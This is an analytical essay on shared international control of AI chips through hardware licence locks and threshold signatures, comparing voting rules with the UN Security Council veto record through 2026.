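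A low threshold would keep the system from depending on agreement among the great powers. If any three of ten members could trigger the switch, a powerful state trying to protect a dangerous project would need at least seven other members to refuse. No single state could trigger the switch or block its use alone. States with the means could still attack a data centre as a last resort, so the organisation would put its sites far from cities to limit casualties.

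Petrie's point about shielded chips suggests that the switch would have to work through licences, each signed by nearly every member. With ten members, the chip would have to require eight signatures so that any three states could block a licence by refusing to sign. A state that was slow to reply or had lost its key would then have the same effect as one that refused. Keeping the chips at sites the organisation ran would help, because its staff could switch them off in person.

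The bigger problem is political, because the United States and China would have no special vote over the switch even though they would own much of the compute it could turn off. The great powers refused a weaker version of that bargain in 1945, and they would probably accept this one only if they were very frightened of AI or of each other.

### A treaty run by two governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty that gives the United States and China special votes over almost everything. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely.

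An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members. Any new decision would need consensus, so each member would have a veto. A technical body under a Director-General would coordinate inspections, track chips and propose changes to the limits. The Council could invite other countries to join its discussions or add them as members, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

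The limits are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. Developers would need permission to use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but not to use fewer. These limits are strict by present standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the maximum.

To get permission, the developer's government would report the planned training run to the technical body and give it access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would check that the code used only approved techniques. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing before it started, and either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes. A laboratory in France or India would therefore need consent from both the United States and China.

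At first, the chips would not check these signatures, so the agreement would rely on people with physical access to the machines. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues hope to add tamper-resistant controls to the chips later. Better controls would allow more uses of AI and fewer inspections.

The Director-General could change the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk. After thirty days the change would need the Executive Council's approval, which either the United States or China could withhold. The technical body could also order a pause in a training run that showed worrying capabilities. The draft's veto over the technical body's decisions appears to cover such an order, so either government could overrule a pause in its own laboratories.

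### How close the hardware is

None of the five designs exists as a working system. The quickest way to build one would be to change the firmware on existing chips. Devices with secure boot already refuse firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature, so a manufacturer could add a licence check without making new hardware. The check would be only as secure as the chip's existing protections. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, which can make the chip accept unauthorised firmware.

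Adding parts to existing machines would take longer. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that a basic tamper-evident enclosure, which would reveal a break-in but not prevent it, could be ready in one to three years. They estimated that a major outside effort to develop a working version of the wider system would need a budget of $10 million to $100 million.

The strongest protection would come from building the security hardware into the AI chips. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chipmakers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading designs. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the old ones useless for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chipmakers started at the end of 2026, locked chips would displace the others between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had been aiming for large-scale deployment by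 2027, which now looks unachievable with this approach. Slower growth in the world's compute would delay the changeover further, because the old chips would stay competitive for longer.

A key panel would also need locks that could withstand governments. Petrie designed his mainly to stop a secret non-state project with about a billion dollars. He treats a government openly trying to unlock chips in its possession as a more ambitious problem. For a key panel, this would be the central problem, since the states with the most chips would be the ones the agreement had to restrain.

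These states would have to trust hardware their rivals had helped make. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor, and that the device could lock itself if the processors' outputs differed. They advise against letting one bloc design the licence mechanism for another's chips, because a deliberate flaw might let the designing bloc restrict those chips in unexpected ways. This would in effect give that bloc a veto the states had not agreed to.

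Inspectors could look for doctored devices by taking a random sample apart. If they took apart one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one from a batch of a thousand doctored devices. That might deter a cautious government, but a 37% chance of missing the whole batch is high for a system meant to reassure military rivals.

Aarne and Petrie are themselves unsure whether states should use the locks to enforce rules. They think an agreement that only verified what each side was doing would probably be more stable, since everyone could respond quickly if one side broke it. If chips enforced the rules and one state found a way around them, the others' chips would still be locked.

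### Who would hold the keys

The permanent members of the Security Council were leading Allied powers in the Second World War, but a panel based on compute would have rather different members. Scher and colleagues write that most frontier AI development is centred in the United States and China. In late 2025 they estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next closest competitor would probably need a couple of years if both countries paused.

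On this measure, only China and the United States among the five permanent members have a strong claim to a key. France, Russia and the United Kingdom could veto a Security Council resolution about AI, but they would have no veto under the draft treaty unless the Executive Council admitted them. Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members to join only if joining suits their security and economic interests, and they leave the membership to negotiation.

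Taiwan and the Netherlands are other candidates because of their roles in chip production. Taiwan is home to the chipmaker TSMC, but it has no seat at the UN and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the agreement without signing it. It already does this with the main nuclear weapons treaty, and it admits international nuclear inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States. The Netherlands would also have leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

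According to Aarne and Petrie, no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. They suggest that states could deliberately keep it that way, so that no member could leave the agreement and make unlocked chips by itself. Even the strongest states could then no longer credibly threaten to leave.

A country could also claim a key because of the damage it could do without one. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with a powerful military that was falling behind in AI might feel pressure to use its forces before it lost its advantage. A lasting say over AI might persuade it to hold back. Russia could make this argument better than most countries. It is the 1945 argument for including the great powers, and it has the same drawback, which is that a state with relatively little of the technology could block the states that had most of it.

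Aarne and Petrie assume a small group of approvers, for example three major states or blocs. They suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. Those states would still need a rule for deciding when to sign, and a unanimity rule would give each an indirect veto over the panel. The United States, China and one or two blocs of other countries seem the most likely members of a small panel, but no government has agreed to such a list.

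### Who controls the chips now

Individual governments and companies hold today's controls on AI chips. The United States, for example, decides whether to license exports of advanced AI chips without needing any other state's agreement. Buterin objects that export controls rest on the attitude that "we trust our side, but not the other side". Export controls are also weaker than compute keys. The United States can block a chip's export or attach conditions to its sale, but an export licence does not let it turn off a chip that is already running abroad.

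A chip manufacturer has something closer to a compute key. If a chip accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, the manufacturer can decide by itself what software the chip will load. Nvidia and several other leading designers of AI chips are American companies, so the US government has more legal power over them than any other government.

Petrie and colleagues describe how these controls could become international. Governments might first require secure hardware for some exported chips and for their own most sensitive data centres. Later, perhaps after a serious AI incident, they might let other countries examine the designs and create an international body to oversee them. In this sequence, the first working locks would probably accept signatures only from an American company or the US government.

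Sharing control would then require one more update to add the other states' keys, and only the existing key holder could sign it. As under the Baruch Plan, the United States would decide when to give up sole control.

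## How many states must agree: blocking power in numbers

States that share control of AI chips must decide how many signatures an action requires. Voting researchers have studied the same question for the Security Council for decades, and their methods apply to keys with little change.

### The Council's rule as a weighted vote

If no member abstains, a substantive resolution passes when all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes.

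The Security Council's voting rule is equivalent to a weighted vote with no veto, in which each elected member has one vote and each permanent member has w votes. A resolution backed by all five permanent members and four elected ones must pass with 5w + 4 votes, but must fail if one of those elected members drops out, so the quota has to be 5w + 4. A resolution backed by four permanent members and all ten elected ones must also fail, so 4w + 10 has to be less than 5w + 4, which means w has to be more than 6. The smallest whole number that works is 7, which makes the quota 39.

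*Squaring the Circle?* (Hosli, Moody and colleagues, 2011) uses these weights to study proposals for reforming the Council. The Charter requires nine of fifteen votes (60%), but the weighted equivalent is 39 of 45 (87%).

If all fifteen members vote yes or no, there are 2^15 = 32,768 possible combinations of votes. A resolution needs nine yes votes, including those of all five permanent members, so at least four of the ten elected members must also vote yes. The elected members' votes can combine in 1,024 ways, and in 176 of these (1 + 10 + 45 + 120), fewer than four vote yes. The resolution passes in the other 848, or 2.6% of all combinations. With the same nine-vote minimum and no veto, it would pass in 9,949 combinations, or 30%.

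More vetoes would greatly reduce the share of voting combinations that pass a resolution. The African Union has proposed six new permanent seats with vetoes, and Hosli and colleagues calculate that only 0.05% of combinations would pass a resolution under that proposal.

The real Council blocks fewer resolutions than this because a permanent member can abstain without vetoing. Suppose each member still votes yes half the time, but permanent members split the other half evenly between abstaining and voting no. The chance of passing a resolution rises from 2.6% to 11%. A key panel that only counted signatures would not get this increase, because abstaining would have the same effect as voting no.

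These percentages are calculated as if every vote were a coin toss, so they don't predict how often the Council passes resolutions. In practice, members rarely vote no, partly because governments usually don't call a vote they expect to lose.

### How much power one vote gives

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote changes the outcome. A member's swings are the combinations of votes that pass a resolution but would no longer pass it if that member switched from yes to no. Dividing that member's swings by the total for all members gives its share of the power.

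A permanent member has a swing in all 848 winning combinations. An elected member has one only when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, which happens in 84 combinations. The total is 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080 swings. A permanent member therefore has 848/5,080 of the power, or 16.7%, and an elected member has 84/5,080, or 1.7%. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (Rushdi and Rushdi, 2023) points out that the ten elected members together have slightly less power than one permanent member.

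The Shapley-Shubik index instead assumes that members join a coalition one at a time, in random order, and credits the member whose arrival lets the coalition win. An elected member gets the credit only if it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members and three other elected ones. Its chance of arriving ninth is 1/15. The eight members ahead of it could be any of 3,003 groups, of which 84 include all five permanent members. Its share of voting power is therefore 1/15 × 84/3,003, or 0.19%. The ten elected members together have 1.9%, and each permanent member has a fifth of the rest, or 19.6%.

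A third index, Deegan-Packel, counts only winning coalitions that would lose if any one member left, and divides the credit for each coalition equally among its members. In the Council, every such coalition has nine members, made up of all five permanent members and four elected ones. A permanent member gets a ninth of the credit in every coalition, while an elected member gets a ninth in 40% of them.

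| Index | One permanent member | One elected member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 16.7% | 1.7% | 10 to 1 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 19.6% | 0.19% | 105 to 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 11.1% | 4.4% | 2.5 to 1 |

With ratios this different, critics of a voting rule can pick an index that makes power look concentrated, and defenders can pick one that makes it look dispersed, as Abe (2026) warns in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*. The indices can even move in opposite directions. When the Council went from six elected members to ten in 1965, each elected member's Banzhaf share rose from 1.59% to 1.65%, while its Shapley-Shubik share fell from 0.22% to 0.19%, according to Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*.

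*The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) classes the Banzhaf index as a measure of I-power, influence over whether a proposal passes, and the Shapley-Shubik index as a measure of P-power, a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. Banzhaf seems the better fit for keys, since a signature helps decide whether a chip runs and there is no fixed prize to divide.

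All of these indices are calculated only from the voting rule, so they give France and the United States equal power. They leave out which governments are allies, what each one wants, and what it might offer or threaten to get it. They also leave out private veto threats, which a permanent member can use to have a draft rewritten.

Kuziemko and Werker, cited by Hosli and colleagues, found that American aid to a country rises by 59% on average when it joins the Council as an elected member. That is a lot to pay for a vote with so little formal power. Perhaps the United States values the legitimacy that a large majority gives a resolution, even when the resolution would pass without the extra votes.

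### A panel of five key holders

Cryptographers had noticed the problem with vetoes by 1979, when Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* showed how to split a key into n shares so that any k of them reveal it and any k − 1 reveal nothing. When k is 2, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, but one holder can't, because lines through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. For a larger k, the scheme uses a curve that takes k points to draw.

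Shamir wrote that requiring everyone's consent gives each member a veto that "can paralyze the activities of the group". If k, the number of members who must agree, is smaller than the whole group, a large enough majority can act, and a large enough minority can still block an action.

His method also allows some members to hold more shares than others. Suppose someone splits a key into 45 shares, any 39 of which are enough to use it, and gives seven to each permanent member of the Council and one to each elected member. The key then follows the Council's voting rule, except that abstaining counts as refusing.

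A real panel would probably be smaller. Suppose five states hold one key each, and each independently agrees to 90% of proposals. Under a 5-of-5 rule, the chance of approval is 0.9^5, or 0.59. A 4-of-5 rule also allows approval when exactly one state refuses, which can happen in five ways. This adds 5 × 0.9^4 × 0.1 and brings the chance to 0.92. A 3-of-5 rule also allows approval when exactly two states refuse, which can happen in ten ways. This adds 10 × 0.9^3 × 0.1^2 and brings the chance to 0.99.

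Five states that each agree 90% of the time would still reject two proposals in five if approval had to be unanimous. If chips needed a fresh approval every three months, and each approval were a separate decision, the chance of a year without a refusal would be 12% under 5-of-5, 71% under 4-of-5 and 97% under 3-of-5.

Unanimity is much better at preventing mistaken approvals, though. Suppose a company proposes a dangerous training run, and each state has a one in ten chance of wrongly approving it.

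| Signatures needed | Approval if each state agrees 9 times in 10 | Approval if each state agrees 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.9% |
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 41% |

Power indices do not show these differences. Each of the five states has a 20% share of power under every rule in the table, because the rules treat all five alike. Abe makes the same point about a nine-member body, whose members have equal power under both unanimity and majority rule, although proposals pass far more easily under majority rule.

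The probabilities in the table depend on the states deciding independently, which is unrealistic because governments respond to the same events and coordinate with their allies. Hosli and colleagues measured how similarly the permanent members voted in the General Assembly between 1946 and 2002, on a scale from 1 (always alike) to −1 (always opposed). Britain and France scored 0.77, the United States and Britain 0.61, and the United States and Russia −0.36.

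Allowing for these patterns lowers the Council's estimated chance of passing a resolution only slightly, from 2.59% to 2.51%. One reason is that agreement among the three Western members roughly cancels out their disagreement with Russia and China.

Blocs can matter a lot more on a key panel. Suppose three of the five states always vote together, the other two always vote together, and each bloc independently agrees nine times in ten. Only two independent decisions remain, so the chance of unanimous approval rises from 0.59 to 0.81. The chance under 4-of-5 falls from 0.92 to 0.81, because approval now requires both blocs. Under 3-of-5 it falls from 0.99 to 0.90, because the larger bloc alone decides the outcome and the other two keys have no effect. If the permanent members held the five keys, the United States, Britain and France could form that larger bloc.

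### Running chips and stopping them

Any rule about how many states must agree to run the chips also determines how many can stop them. If k of n states must sign, then any n − k + 1 states can stop the chips by refusing.

If the chips need signatures from k of n states to run, the smallest group that can stop them by refusing has n − k + 1 states. When m states refuse, n − m are left to sign. The chips stop if n − m < k, which is the same as m > n − k, and the smallest whole number greater than n − k is n − k + 1.

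If five states hold keys, any one of them can stop the chips under a 5-of-5 rule. Stopping them takes two states under a 4-of-5 rule and three under a 3-of-5 rule. With n states, the number needed to run the chips and the number needed to stop them always add up to n + 1, so a rule that makes the chips harder to run also makes them easier to stop. A 3-of-5 panel could also lose two keys and still run the chips, while a 5-of-5 panel could not lose any.

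The formula also applies to the Council's nine-vote minimum. Seven of the fifteen members (15 − 9 + 1) can defeat a resolution by withholding their votes, even if no permanent member objects.

If k of n states must sign a restriction, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing. Requiring unanimity therefore lets a single state prevent the use of compute when the signatures grant permission, but lets it prevent limits on that use when the signatures impose a restriction.

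Suppose three approvers agree about how dangerous each training run is but differ in how much risk they will accept. Approver A will accept up to a 1% chance of a serious accident, B up to 5% and C up to 20%. A company proposes a run with a 3% risk of one. If all three must sign before the chips can run, A refuses and the run does not happen. If the chips run unless all three sign a restriction, B and C decline and the run goes ahead.

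| Risk of the run | All three must sign to permit | Two of three must sign, either to permit or to restrict | All three must sign to restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| 3% | Stopped | Runs | Runs |
| 10% | Stopped | Stopped | Runs |
| 30% | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

If all three states must agree to permit an action, A, the most cautious, has control, and if all three must agree to restrict it, C, the most risk-tolerant, does. If two signatures are enough, B decides in both cases.

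A larger panel is likely to have more extreme members. Aarne and Petrie make this point about the most risk-tolerant members, and it also applies to the most cautious. If each state's limit were a random number between 0% and 10%, the lowest limit on a panel of three would average 2.5% and the highest 7.5%. On a panel of ten, they would average 0.9% and 9.1%.

The state at the extreme may also be mistaken. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want the common good and can each act alone. If each relies on its own judgement, the group will act more often than it should, because one member who overestimates the benefits is enough to make it act. A panel that needed only one licence would have this problem, which is why it would approve the dangerous run in the earlier table 41% of the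 time. A panel that required every signature would have the reverse problem, since one state that overestimated the danger could stop a safe run.

The Council's veto mostly works like a rule requiring unanimity to impose restrictions. If one permanent member vetoes sanctions, other countries remain free to trade as before. The permanent member least troubled by a situation therefore decides whether the Council does anything about it. Peacekeeping missions are an exception, because they need the Council's permission to continue.

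The record of vetoes on sanctions is therefore good evidence about a panel that must agree on new restrictions, but much weaker evidence about one that must agree to keep chips running, where a single refusal would stop them.

### The case for supermajorities

Under a supermajority rule such as 4-of-5, no single state can prevent a restriction or shut down the chips by refusing to agree. Aarne and Petrie also consider giving some states more votes than others, and suggest that even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

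The main objection is that the other states could use their votes against a major state, which is one reason major states would want a blocking vote. By the formula above, each would need n − k + 1 votes. If every major state had that many, the supermajority rule would in effect require all of them to agree. The Council's threshold of 39 votes out of 45 works this way.

Aarne and Petrie also reply to the objection, arguing that the ability to overrule one state could be useful if that state were gaining too much power from AI, and that governments might accept the risk if they were unsure which of them would be overruled. This argument is reasonable for states with middling AI capabilities, but it is unlikely to persuade the leading state, which would probably realize that the others wanted to restrain it.

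A ban on rules that single out one state would make supermajorities safer. Aarne and Petrie think such a ban would be hard to write precisely enough, since a rule can apply to every state on paper and still hurt only one.

Another option is to exempt any state that loses the vote. Rushdi and Rushdi write that the Arab League required unanimity when it began in 1945 and later adopted majority voting, but its majority decisions bind only the states that accept them. They think this may explain why the League has achieved so little. A key panel that let states opt out would have the same weakness, because the state that most needed restraining could ignore the restriction.

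Under a 4-of-5 rule, a state with one reliable ally can still block a restriction. Britain and France would each have had such an ally for most of the UN's history. Russia and China might not have, since their General Assembly votes between 1946 and 2002 correlated at only 0.11. A rule that treats all five states alike can therefore protect some of them much better than others.

A panel could also set different thresholds for restrictions and licences. Suppose a new restriction needs four of five signatures, while a licence needs only two. Two states could then block a restriction, and four could shut down the chips by refusing to sign licences, but no state could do either alone. However, four states together could impose a restriction on the fifth and shut down its chips, so a state that feared being the fifth would still hold out for a veto.

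## Deadlock in crises: what the veto has stopped

A voting rule determines what each state can block, but how often a state blocks something depends on the subject of the vote. The Security Council's vetoes cluster around a few conflicts in which a permanent member was protecting itself or an ally.

### The count so far

The permanent members had cast 320 vetoes against 265 proposals as of 7 April 2026, according to SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), a table on the website that updates Sievers and Daws's handbook. There are more vetoes than proposals because several members can veto the same one. The count excludes two vetoes at private meetings on the choice of a Secretary-General, in 1953 and 1996, because the official record does not name the states responsible. The Soviet Union and the United States later acknowledged them.

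Permanent members have vetoed two more drafts since. Russia and China blocked the extension of the Iran sanctions panel in September, and Russia blocked the American draft on Western Sahara in October. The total is now 323 vetoes against 267 proposals. It excludes the American vote against Russia's rival draft because that draft would have failed anyway. The UK Government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains this convention, which is the usual one.

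The table below groups the vetoes by period. It combines the vote-by-vote list in SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) with the vetoes of 2026. The last column includes the two private votes.

| Period | China | France | Soviet Union / Russia | United Kingdom | United States | Proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–59 | 1 | 4 | 85 | 2 | 0 | 90 |
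| 1960s | 0 | 0 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| 1970s | 2 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 21 | 34 |
| 1980s | 0 | 7 | 4 | 15 | 46 | 50 |
| 1990s | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 2000s | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| 2010s | 9 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 3 | 22 |
| 2020 to October 2026 | 7 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 9 | 28 |
| Total | 23 | 18 | 158 | 30 | 94 | 267 |

The Soviet total for the early years is a little misleading because it includes many vetoes that only kept countries out of the UN, often temporarily. The Soviet Union cast 51 of the 60 vetoes on membership. Sievers and Daws explain that it believed Western states were unfairly excluding the socialist countries of Eastern Europe, and it repeatedly vetoed some of the West's preferred applicants. In December 1955 it vetoed Japan's application twice in three days. Excluding membership votes, the Soviet Union and Russia have together cast 107 vetoes and the United States has cast 87.

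The legal scholar Michael Scharf, cited by Security Council Report, divides the Cold War into periods before and after 1965. In the first period, the Soviet Union vetoed often and the United States never did, because most UN members leaned towards the West. Then dozens of former colonies joined and the majority shifted. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970 and has cast more than any other state since. A state only benefits from a veto when it would otherwise lose the vote. In the 1950s the United States could usually defeat a draft by persuading friendly states not to support it, so its lack of vetoes doesn't show that it was more willing to compromise.

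Since 1970 the United States has used its veto most often to protect Israel. Between 1974 and 1981 it also joined Britain and France in vetoing ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia. All three countries had strong economic ties with South Africa. The Council imposed only two sanctions regimes during the Cold War, on Southern Rhodesia and on South Africa.

Vetoes became rare in the 1990s. Moscow cast none between February 1984 and May 1993, and the United States was so dominant that other states either accepted its lead or could do little to resist it. Vetoes became more frequent after 2000, and the increase sped up after war broke out in Syria in 2011. In 2024, permanent members vetoed seven drafts, the most in any year since 1986. Britain and France have not used their vetoes since December 1989, and China has not cast a veto alone since 1999.

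Permanent members have blocked 64 proposals since 2000. Of these, 21 were about Israel and the Palestinians and 18 were about Syria, together three-fifths of the total. Ukraine comes next with six, all vetoed by Russia.

### Syria

In 2011 Bashar al-Assad's government used force against protesters, and the uprising turned into a civil war. Syria was a long-standing Russian ally and hosted a Russian naval base. Over the next twelve years Russia vetoed 18 draft resolutions on the war, and China joined it on ten.

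The early drafts were meant to pressure Assad. One in October 2011 condemned the crackdown and raised the possibility of sanctions. It won nine votes, the minimum needed to pass, while Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained. Two drafts in 2012 would have backed an Arab League plan for a political transition and threatened sanctions, and one in May 2014 would have referred the war to the International Criminal Court. Russia and China vetoed all four. Both had abstained in March 2011 when the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and they complained that NATO had used this permission to help overthrow the Libyan government.

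Two more drafts, in late 2016, dealt with the battle for Aleppo, where Russian aircraft were supporting Assad's army. On 8 October Russia vetoed a French-led draft that had won eleven votes. Russia's own draft won only four, according to SCProcedure's list of competing drafts. Six further drafts concerned chemical weapons, five concerned aid, and one concerned a ceasefire in Idlib province.

Russia used its vetoes to bargain over aid to Syria. Since 2014 the Council had let UN convoys enter the country through four border crossings without the government's consent, and Russia wanted the aid to go through Damascus. The Council kept only two crossings open after Russia and China vetoed a renewal in December 2019, and only one after they vetoed two more drafts in July 2020. Most other members disliked each narrower resolution but preferred it to losing every crossing.

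The Council could also act when the United States and Russia had already agreed. In September 2013 it unanimously required Syria to give up its chemical weapons, two weeks after the two governments negotiated a plan.

The war killed several hundred thousand people, and Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The Council's disagreement over Syria had been largely about Assad. In 2025 the Council showed considerable unity on the country, according to Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast January 2026* (2026).

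Most of the vetoed drafts probably would not have changed the war in Syria. Russia would have gone on arming Assad, and nobody could have forced it to bomb less. The draft referring Syria to the International Criminal Court was different because the referral would have taken effect immediately, without cooperation from Syria or Russia. Syria was not a member of the court, so the prosecutor could not investigate crimes there without a referral. Arresting anyone would still have been hard, but the veto alone kept the case out of the court.

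### Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and other Palestinian militants attacked Israel, killing roughly 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. By September 2025 the war that followed had killed more than 65,000 Palestinians, according to Global Issues' *Security Council* (2025). Permanent members vetoed nine proposals about the war in that time.

| Date | Proposal | Vetoed by | Yes–no–abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
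| 18 October 2023 | Brazilian draft for humanitarian pauses | United States | 12–1–2 |
| 25 October 2023 | American draft for pauses, affirming the right to self-defence | China, Russia | 10–3–2 |
| 8 December 2023 | Emirati draft for an immediate humanitarian ceasefire | United States | 13–1–1 |
| 22 December 2023 | Russian amendment for a suspension of hostilities | United States | 10–1–4 |
| 20 February 2024 | Algerian draft for a ceasefire | United States | 13–1–1 |
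| 22 March 2024 | American draft calling a ceasefire imperative | China, Russia | 11–3–1 |
| 20 November 2024 | Elected members' draft for a ceasefire | United States | 14–1–0 |
| 4 June 2025 | Elected members' draft for a ceasefire | United States | 14–1–0 |
| 18 September 2025 | Elected members' draft for a ceasefire | United States | 14–1–0 |

The United States gave fairly consistent reasons for its vetoes. In December 2023 it said a ceasefire would "only plant the seeds for the next war", as quoted in Armenpress' *US vetoes UNSC resolution demanding ceasefire in Gaza*. In November 2024 it objected that the wording would let Hamas keep about 100 hostages until after the fighting stopped, according to GZERO Media's *US vetoes Gaza ceasefire resolution*. China and Russia complained that the American draft of March 2024 did not demand a ceasefire.

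Three days after that veto, the Council adopted a resolution from its ten elected members demanding a ceasefire for the rest of Ramadan, with the United States abstaining. The fighting continued. A ceasefire came in October 2025 under a plan the United States had proposed, and in November the Council endorsed the plan by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining.

American policy probably mattered more than the American veto. The United States was Israel's main arms supplier, so it could have pushed for a ceasefire at any time without the Council. Without American pressure, Israel might well have ignored another Council demand for one, as both sides did in March 2024. But the vetoes did spare Israel a series of legal obligations, and breaking them could have become grounds for sanctions.

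### The Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck back at Israel and at countries that hosted American bases, and stopped most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries a fifth of the world's oil.

On 11 March the Council adopted a resolution, proposed by Bahrain for the Gulf states and Jordan, that condemned Iran's strikes on its neighbours. It did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. China and Russia called the text unbalanced but abstained. Russia had drafted its own text, which named no country and urged everyone to stop fighting. According to Security Council Report's *The Middle East Crisis* (2026), that draft won only four votes, too few to pass, so the American vote against it was not a veto.

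Bahrain then drafted a resolution to reopen the strait. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) follows the draft through six revisions. The version of 21 March invoked Chapter VII, allowed states to use "all necessary means", the UN's usual phrase for force, and threatened sanctions. Bahrain circulated its revisions under a silence procedure, which treats a text as agreed unless a member objects by a deadline. China and Russia objected twice. Bahrain removed the reference to Chapter VII but kept the permission to use force. It also narrowed the area covered and added a time limit, though not all of these changes survived.

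France objected too, and the drafters narrowed the authorisation to "all defensive means necessary". The final version strongly encouraged states to coordinate defensive measures, such as escorting merchant ships, but did not authorise any action. On 7 April eleven members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it. They argued that governments could still read it as legitimising force without clear limits, and that it ignored the attacks that had started the war.

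Lederer and Amiri (2026), in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*, doubted that the final text would have affected the war even if the Council had adopted it. The first version might have affected it by giving a naval coalition legal cover to fight Iran in the Strait of Hormuz, though several American allies had already said they would not join such an operation. JNS's *UN Security Council decries Iran over Strait of Hormuz blockade* reports that after the veto, Iran kept up its blockade and the United States imposed its own in response.

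### Drafts that never reach a vote

In May 2026 Bahrain and the United States proposed another draft, which called on Iran to stop attacking ships. It also addressed Iran's mines and illegal tolls in the strait, where traffic had fallen by more than 90% (United Nations, 2026). The draft had 138 co-sponsors, but China and Russia raised objections and it never came to a vote. Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast August 2026* (2026) judges that the two countries would probably have vetoed it.

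Diplomats call it a pocket veto when a permanent member threatens to vote no, or everyone understands that it would, and the sponsors drop or weaken the draft. The earlier Hormuz draft went through the same process before it was vetoed.

In early 1999 NATO governments wanted to use force to stop Yugoslavia's repression of Kosovo's Albanians. Russia had made clear that it would veto any authorisation, and China was also opposed, so NATO's members never put a draft resolution to a vote. They began bombing in March without authorisation. The threatened Russian veto does not appear in the official list for 1999, which has only a Chinese veto on a UN mission in neighbouring Macedonia.

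Rwanda is harder to classify. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide of the Tutsi, the Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force there from about 2,500 to 270. No draft to reinforce the mission came to a vote that month. The United States had wanted to withdraw the force completely, which surely discouraged anyone who hoped to enlarge it. In May the Council authorised 5,500 troops. Fear of an American veto may have delayed that decision, but it does not explain why governments sent hardly any of those troops before the killing ended in July.

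Researchers have trouble counting pocket vetoes for similar reasons. A written record exists only if somebody circulates the draft as a Council document, and sponsors seldom do that unless they expect it to pass. Evidence of open threats is usually anecdotal. Implied threats are even harder to establish because the state can deny making them. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* suggests that a think tank or university could interview Council members and keep a register of who threatened to veto what, and how.

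Official counts can also overstate how much the veto stops, because sponsors sometimes press for a vote they expect to lose. The elected members had little reason to think the United States would accept their Gaza draft of September 2025, three months after it had vetoed a similar one. But the vote made the United States defend its position in public while the other fourteen members voted in favor.

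The Council may therefore be deadlocked even in a year with few vetoes. In the first half of 2026, China and Russia vetoed only one draft and no other permanent member vetoed any, but nobody called a vote on Ukraine, the occupied Palestinian territory, Myanmar or Sudan.

### How much the Council still does

Critics often call the Council paralysed. CIVICUS Lens' *UN Security Council*, written from the viewpoint of civil society groups, uses that word to describe the Council's record on Gaza, Sudan, Ukraine and Afghanistan.

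The Council still adopts far more resolutions than its members veto. In 2025 it adopted 44, while the United States vetoed two drafts and Russia vetoed two amendments. But the number of resolutions has fallen every year since 2021, when there were 57, and the 2025 total was the lowest since 1991. The share adopted unanimously has also fallen, from 84% between 2014 and 2023 to 65% in 2024, 61% in 2025 and 57% (eight of fourteen) in the first half of 2026.

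The Council's presidential statements and press statements carry less weight than resolutions, but they need the agreement of all fifteen members, and they have declined much faster. In 2025 the Council issued eight presidential statements, 64% below the 2011–2020 average of 22 a year, and 34 press statements, 61% below the 2013–2022 average of 88. Resolutions, which can pass while several members abstain, were 25% below their 2014–2023 average of 59 a year.

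This comparison is rough because the Council has to vote on many resolutions to keep a mission or sanctions regime from lapsing, but it never has to issue a statement. The comparison is still some of the best available evidence on what happens under a unanimity rule when relations among the members get worse.

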